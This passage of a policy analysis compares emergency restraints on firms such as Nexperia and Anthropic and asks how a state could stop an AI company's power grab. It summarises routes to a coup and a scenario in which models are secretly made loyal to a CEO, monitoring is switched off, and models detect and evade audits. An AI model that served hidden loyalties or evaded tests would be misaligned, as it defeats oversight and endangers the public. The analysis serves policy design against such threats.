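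Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

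### Why these restraints were fast, and how well they lasted

The table lists the Dutch minister's and the Amsterdam court's actions against Nexperia separately because they had different results. Time to effect runs from each official decision or request, because the date of the first alarm is uncertain in every case.

| | Minister's order on Nexperia | Court's suspension of Zhang | Export order on Anthropic | Pentagon designation |
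|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Same day | Same day | Hours | Same day for some agencies |
| Evidence | Signs that Zhang was moving assets abroad | Complaints from board members | Amazon's report, with no details in the letter | Four-page memo, written afterwards |
| Hearing beforehand | Wingtech says it was blindsided | Closed hearing that day, fuller one in January | None | None, after months of contract talks |
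| Firm's cooperation | Managers kept the business running | Board members asked for it, but the Chinese subsidiaries broke away | Complied and negotiated | Refused the terms and sued |
| Reversal | Suspended after 50 days | Still in force | Lifted after 18 days | One designation struck down, the other upheld so far |

Much of the speed came from broad laws that officials could apply to problems they weren't written for. The Dutch parliament wrote its law for post-war shortages, and the US Congress wrote the 2010 procurement law to guard against saboteurs. One minister or secretary could use such a law without asking a judge first, much as a few Fed governors could lend to AIG. President Truman's steel seizure failed because he had no such law. Commerce's legal basis was doubtful, but it lasted long enough to get results.

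The firm's compliance mattered just as much, because the Commerce Department could not switch off Fable 5 itself and depended on Anthropic's staff to do it. Anthropic had good reasons to obey, including the threat of prosecution and its hope of getting the model back quickly. Nexperia's European managers complied with the Dutch rulings, but the same rulings failed in China, where local managers had the support of the owner and the courts. Neither government has had to enforce an order like this at home against insiders determined to defy it.

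A short restraint can also escape review almost as completely as a rescue does. Legion sued 11 days after the export order, and the order ended seven days later. Lin took 17 days to issue her first injunction against the Pentagon, which was fast for a court. An agency can therefore stop a firm for two or three weeks on a weak legal theory, get the concessions it wants and withdraw the order before any judge rules on whether it was lawful.

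These actions were also prone to error. Commerce meant to cut off foreigners but cut off Americans too, and it initially barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they might have helped repair. The Dutch minister tried to protect the supply of chips but set off a chain of events that disrupted it. The Pentagon announced its conclusion before it had written down its reasons. A few days of consultation might have prevented some of this, though probably not China's retaliation.

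The suspension of Zhang has held up best, and it was the only one of the four actions that a judge approved before it took effect. One case proves little, and the Amsterdam court was also helped by witnesses from Nexperia's own board. But the case does show that involving a judge at the start need not add more than a day, if the law lets the judge act on reasonable doubts and return to the facts later.

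The officials' motives are hardest to judge in the export case. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein thought the company could see it as part of a vindictive campaign. But the evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where a judge found it in the officials' own words. Commerce was responding to a report from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and it lifted the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Because Commerce never had to defend its reasons in court, outsiders still cannot tell whether it was stopping a dangerous product or pressuring a company the administration disliked.

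## Would stopping a corporate power grab be fast or slow?

Nobody accused Nexperia or Anthropic of trying to take over a country. No government has had to stop an AI company whose leaders wanted to do that, so any answer has to rely on scenarios and on the powers officials already have.

### How a company's leaders could seize power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought argues that AI systems that do the same work better than humans would remove this limit on power, and describes three ways a small group could take advantage.

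- **Singular loyalty:** A leader replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. A head of state might insist that military robots follow presidential orders, without a clear rule for orders that break the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** A system that developers have secretly trained to serve one person could pass an army's safety tests, act only after the army had installed it, and train its successors to serve the same person.
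- **Exclusive access:** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into computers.

The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But all three routes require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The first two also require governments or armies to have installed that AI.

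Kastner (2025) imagines such a plot in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2027 the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He consults an unmonitored AI model that never refuses a request, and its assessment is that it could make all the company's models secretly loyal to him. In August he persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra access, on the pretext of a secret investigation into spies. He has some of the monitoring switched off, and copies of the model carry out the rest of the plan.

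Later that year, the president creates an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access. Officials have restrained the company within months, but its newest model already serves the chief executive and trains its successor to do the same. Rival companies audit that successor and find no sign of this, because it can detect tests. The president gradually becomes a figurehead, so the chief executive never needs an open coup.

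Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI systems do not themselves take over. These are guesses, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain they are. The scenario requires that developers can give an AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and that one company is well ahead of the others and has a power-hungry chief. In an AI Futures Project cross-post, Kastner called the scenario one plausible story among a few that seemed about equally likely.

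A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that subtle manipulation could shift politics that far. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that a secretly loyal AI would multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would raise odds of one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. The plotter would also take a large personal risk, because he could not tell a loyal AI from one pretending to be loyal.

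### The case that the state would use force

A state has police and soldiers, which a company normally lacks. If executives announced that they would no longer obey the law, officials could use the police instead of filing a competition suit and waiting six years. A federal judge can issue a search or arrest warrant the same day, after hearing only from the government. Police can also arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good grounds to suspect a serious crime, and a judge must normally review the arrest within 48 hours.

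The state can arrest a company's chief executive in an afternoon, though convicting the company takes months at best. If the police were not enough, the president could send troops under the Insurrection Act, which applies when resistance makes it impractical to enforce federal law through the courts. President George H. W. Bush invoked it two days after riots began in Los Angeles in 1992.

This view seems right about an open threat, as long as the state's forces are loyal and stronger than anything the company controls. That would be true today, but it might not be if an army relied on autonomous weapons that the company could hack, one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes.

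Leaders who understood this would avoid an open confrontation until they expected to win it. The prospect of armed force deters crude attempts but also gives serious plotters a reason to stay hidden, and the state is much slower to act against a hidden attempt.

### A company that openly defies an order

Suppose a federal agency lawfully orders a company to stop running its newest model. The chief executive refuses on television, and the company keeps running it.

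The refusal alerts the agency at once. Officials also have something like a deadline, because every hour the model keeps running gives the company more time to copy it to other sites or use it to prepare for a fight.

Officials could decide within a day or two to order the company to stop. The order would probably rest on a law with criminal penalties, as export orders do, but a cautious government would still ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The company would surely argue that the agency lacked authority, which is why President Truman lost the steel case. The judge would mainly need to know whether the agency had the power and whether the company had disobeyed. The government would not have to prove that anyone was planning a coup. A company generally has to obey a court order while it appeals, and the judge can fine the firm or jail its executives for contempt.

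Whether an order to stop took effect would depend on who cooperated besides the chief executive. The chief executive would refuse, but thousands of employees and suppliers would have to decide whether to risk prison too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Copying a model file involves no such chokepoint, but running a frontier model for many users takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. A cloud provider or power company could cut off the chips or the electricity even if every executive at the firm refused to help.

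Copies of the model abroad would be the hardest to stop. The Dutch rulings against Nexperia never took effect in its Chinese factories, and a model is much easier to move than a factory. Even so, the main restraint would probably take effect within hours or days. The company might dispute the original order for years, but by then the outcome would matter mostly for damages and for the next case.

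### An employee who suspects a hidden loyalty

Suppose an engineer tells officials that the company's next model may secretly serve the chief executive. She saw colleagues switch off monitoring during a training run and later found that some logs were missing. The company says it was looking for a spy and denies everything else.

Kastner's plotter needs only a few helpers and gives them a cover story, so no employee knows the whole plan, and the state learns of it from one person who saw a small part. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties when companies break it, according to the California Legislature. But as AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer people will be able to notice anything.

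Nothing would force officials to decide by Sunday night. The model would answer questions normally, customers would stay, and each agency could reasonably ask for one more test, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. The company would probably not refuse to cooperate, because refusing would make it look guilty. It could offer an internal review, hire an auditor and hand over selected records, all of which would take time.

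It is also unclear which legal power the government could use. A search warrant requires good grounds to believe that officials will find evidence of a crime, and training a model to favour the boss may not be a crime. Seditious conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to use force against the government, so a chief executive who plotted only with an AI might not be guilty of it. The first crime that prosecutors could prove might be lying to investigators or destroying records, much as they convicted Arthur Andersen over shredding documents rather than over Enron's accounts.

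A court would need more than the engineer's suspicion. In an invented example, officials think there is a 5 percent chance she is right, and they have a test that catches half of all hidden loyalties and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. If the test flags this model, the probability rises to about 34 percent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2.7 percent, which is still too high to be reassuring when the harm could be so large.

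A 34 percent chance is probably too low for a preliminary injunction, but it is well above the 20 percent threshold for acting at once in the earlier example of a $1 billion halt and a $4 billion threat. So the same evidence could justify an emergency halt and still fail in court. The evidence would be even weaker if a model recognised the test and behaved well during it.

Officials could ask for something short of a shutdown. A judge might order the company to preserve the model, its training data and its access records, and to wait before using the model to build a successor. Existing products would stay online, so a mistaken order would do little harm. The wait would also keep the model from passing any hidden loyalty to a successor in the meantime.

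Without a law written for this purpose, getting even that order would probably take weeks, and a full restraint could take months or years. California took 118 days to sue OpenAI even though the company had published much of the evidence.

### The June 2026 order as a precedent

The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a tested emergency brake on an AI company, and it was fast. According to War on the Rocks, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce sent its letter after a 24-hour scramble. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

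An order like this would do much less against insiders with an unreleased model. Amazon's researchers could find the flaw because they could use Fable 5, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. The letter also named two specific models, as Harvard Law Review points out. Officials would have to know another model existed before they could restrict it.

The order barred only foreign nationals, so by itself it would not have stopped American executives from using either model, let alone an unreleased one. It might have helped them by removing foreign colleagues who could have noticed something wrong. Commerce also relied on Anthropic to switch the models off. Company leaders plotting a power grab could shut down the public service, report that they had complied, and keep a copy running for their own use.

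The order is good evidence that officials can decide within a day and that a cooperative company can comply within hours, but it is very little evidence about a company that wants to deceive officials.

This matters more if the unreleased models are much stronger. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot check the size of the gap, but the companies' replies fit the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

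A company may keep its strongest model internal because the model is dangerous, so holding it back is not evidence of a plot. But doing so also gives a few people exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is one of Forethought's three routes to a power grab. Caution and a plot would look alike from outside, so officials need a way to see who uses the model and for what.

Governments have little insight into what unreleased AI models can do. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that lawmakers lacked any meaningful insight into these models. That slightly overstates the problem, because large developers must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the company writes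 both the assessment and the summary, so a chief executive planning a power grab would be very unlikely to report it as a risk.

The federal government has its own framework for dealing with new models. It had not published the framework as of mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The government would also be restraining one of its own suppliers. When Commerce eased the June order, it let major American firms and government agencies use Mythos 5 while the public still could not use Fable 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude even after calling Anthropic a security risk. If agencies relied on a company's AI to defend their networks, shutting down that AI could weaken the state just when it expected an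 attack.

Officials might then hesitate for much the same reason they hesitated to prosecute HSBC. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would make it easier to cut off any one of them, and would stop a single hidden loyalty from spreading through the whole government.

### How far AI could advance during a case

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate, the number of doublings during a legal process is its length in months divided by 3.6.

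| Period | Length | Doublings | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search case, investigation to remedies ruling | 75 months | 20.8 | about 1.9 million times as long |
| Google search case, complaint to remedies ruling | 59 months | 16.4 | about 86,000 times as long |
| OpenAI's disclosure to California's lawsuit | 118 days | 1.1 | about 2.1 times as long |
| The June export order | 18 days | 0.16 | about 12 percent longer |

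The Google figures are not a forecast, because a trend measured over a short period probably won't continue for six years. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. Another 20.8 doublings would take that to about 50 million hours, or some 25,000 years of full-time work, and the measure may mean little at that length. METR's 2025 estimate of a doubling about every seven months would give fewer than 11 doublings during the Google case, or roughly a 1,700-fold increase.

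A longer time horizon on software tasks also does not directly give a company more power over a state. And the calculation assumes that the company keeps improving its models throughout the case, but a restraint that stopped training would slow that improvement. The June order left Anthropic free to continue its research.

Still, the comparison does not depend much on the exact rate. Technology would be very different by the end of a case as long as Google's, but would change very little in 18 days. The time horizon would grow by only about 5 percent during an extra week for a hearing. Days matter if an attack is already under way, but otherwise there is usually time to involve a judge.

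### Proposals for a faster mode

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would give officials a power designed for AI. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require large developers to be able to stop their models. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to cut off users or shut a model down.

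The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges to rule. The Supreme Court upheld the same design for surface mines, where the government acts first and holds a hearing later, but the mining law also required a quick decision on temporary relief.

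The bill would work much better against open defiance than against a hidden loyalty. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a model
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of damage
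- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The trigger for interfering with a shutdown instruction clearly covers the defiant company. The two triggers about unintended conduct are a poor fit for a power grab, because a secretly loyal model does what the chief executive wants. The government could argue that the chief executive's secret wishes are not the company's intentions, but that is an awkward argument to make in an emergency.

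Hiding an intention from monitors is the closest match for a hidden loyalty. But the secretary would have to determine that this had already happened, and an employee's suspicion would not be enough. Lieu's description of the bill as a response to models that pose a catastrophic risk is broader than the July text.

The bill might not cover unreleased models. It applies to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that a company keeps to itself has no customers and no revenue, so the company could argue that the bill does not cover that model. The secretary could close this gap by changing the definitions, but would have to do it before the emergency.

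The fines would not deter plotters who expect to be running the country, either. A company that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing, or $7.3 billion over a year, but that is a serious threat only if the company wants to stay in business.

California's plan relies more on early detection. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026, including state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so court review would come afterwards. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, as the Lost Coast Outpost reported in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

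The expert panel behind the plan also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It would also protect contractors and former employees who report problems. Each measure would give officials a better chance of hearing about a hidden loyalty.

The panel also suggests that the state, not the companies, could assign auditors. A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them, and state assignment would address this weakness. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports the shutdown power, but legislators have not yet passed it.

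Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both California's plan and a federal outline, the SAFE AI Act, for not defining what counts as an emergency. The federal outline, announced on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators had been negotiating another power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for developers.

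Vague triggers are a bigger problem for a hidden loyalty than for a runaway model. Officials can see a runaway model attacking other companies' systems, but they would have to argue about whether a hidden loyalty that nobody had seen was an "immediate" danger.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only after showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic has an interest in limiting what the government can do to it. But going to court first need not be slow, since the Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive on the day it received the request.

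The government would have to prove that catastrophe was imminent, whereas the Amsterdam judges needed only well-founded reasons to doubt the company's management. Such proof would be very hard to find against a secretly loyal model, which might behave perfectly for a year. The bill would be far more useful against insiders if Congress kept the early hearing but allowed a short freeze on reasonable suspicion.

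In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different set of measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators and the wait would help most against a hidden loyalty. Evaluators inside the company could notice missing logs or unusual access without depending on a whistleblower. The wait would give them two or three months to examine a model before it could influence its successor. At METR's rate, that would delay progress by between half and four-fifths of a doubling. Blocking training is also a deeper intervention in a company's operations than blocking a release.

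Amodei runs one of the companies that the rules would restrain, so legislators should check that evaluators could also see what the chief executive does. In Kastner's story, ordinary monitoring fails because the person at the top can switch it off. The AI Futures Project argues that monitoring should cover every employee, be tamper-proof, and be in place before AI systems can hide their goals. It expects that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to them, much more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing bad goals of their own.

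### Fast powers in the wrong hands

If the government could stop AI companies within hours, a president could misuse that power, and so could a corporate plotter with influence over the president. In Kastner's scenario, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close rival AI projects and give their computing power to OpenBrain. Officials think they are strengthening national security, but they are removing the only organisations that could expose the plot.

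The AI Kill Switch Act could be abused. An emergency order could make a company suspend users whom the secretary considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. A hostile secretary could wait for a covered incident and then name political opponents. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and judges might well strike it down, but perhaps not until after an election. Judge Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, so this risk is plausible.

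Lieu replies that presidents already use powers like this, with fewer rules. He complains that the government's current approach has no risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and writes, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His bill would let officials start with milder measures, such as slowing a model down.

This is a good argument for a statute, but his bill only partly answers the objection. It would add a new power without limiting the export powers that Commerce used in June, so a president could still choose whichever route had the weaker checks. To answer the objection fully, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model in an emergency.

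Critics of the current approach object to how much discretion it gives the government. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that President Trump's June executive order on AI relies on broad discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Cato Institute warns that after the export order, AI companies will have to keep watching for the next "creative" use of an old law. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe deployments if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

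Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) defends informal pressure instead, arguing that contacts between AI companies and national security officials have worked fairly well because those officials understand AI better than Congress does and can keep up with a field that changes within weeks. That may be true of companies that want the government's goodwill, but someone plotting a power grab would also want that goodwill, for different reasons. Kastner's chief executive briefs officials every week and uses the meetings to argue against more oversight.

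Another way to make it harder for one official to misuse a shutdown power is to require more people to agree to its use. Two boards and the Treasury secretary had to agree before officials could protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and they did so in a weekend. A shutdown power could similarly require approval from an independent board and a judge, and expire after two weeks unless a court renewed it. These safeguards would delay a shutdown by a few days at most. They would be weaker if the president could dismiss the whole board.

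Some checks can come from outside the federal executive. In March 2026 the Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's information security chief to review new federal supply-chain-risk designations. If a designation seems improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. That would soften a blacklisting, though it would not reverse a shutdown. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress's approval for major uses of AI within the government, which would prevent a president from unilaterally replacing soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI. Those people now restrain a president partly because their interests and values differ from the president's.

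An emergency power that only the president's appointees can use would be worthless if the president were on the company's side. In Kastner's scenario, a politician with close ties to OpenBrain's chief executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. States, or a court acting on a request from the company's own directors, as in Amsterdam, would also need some power to act. Giving more people that power would produce more false alarms, so wider access would suit a short freeze on training much better than a full shutdown.
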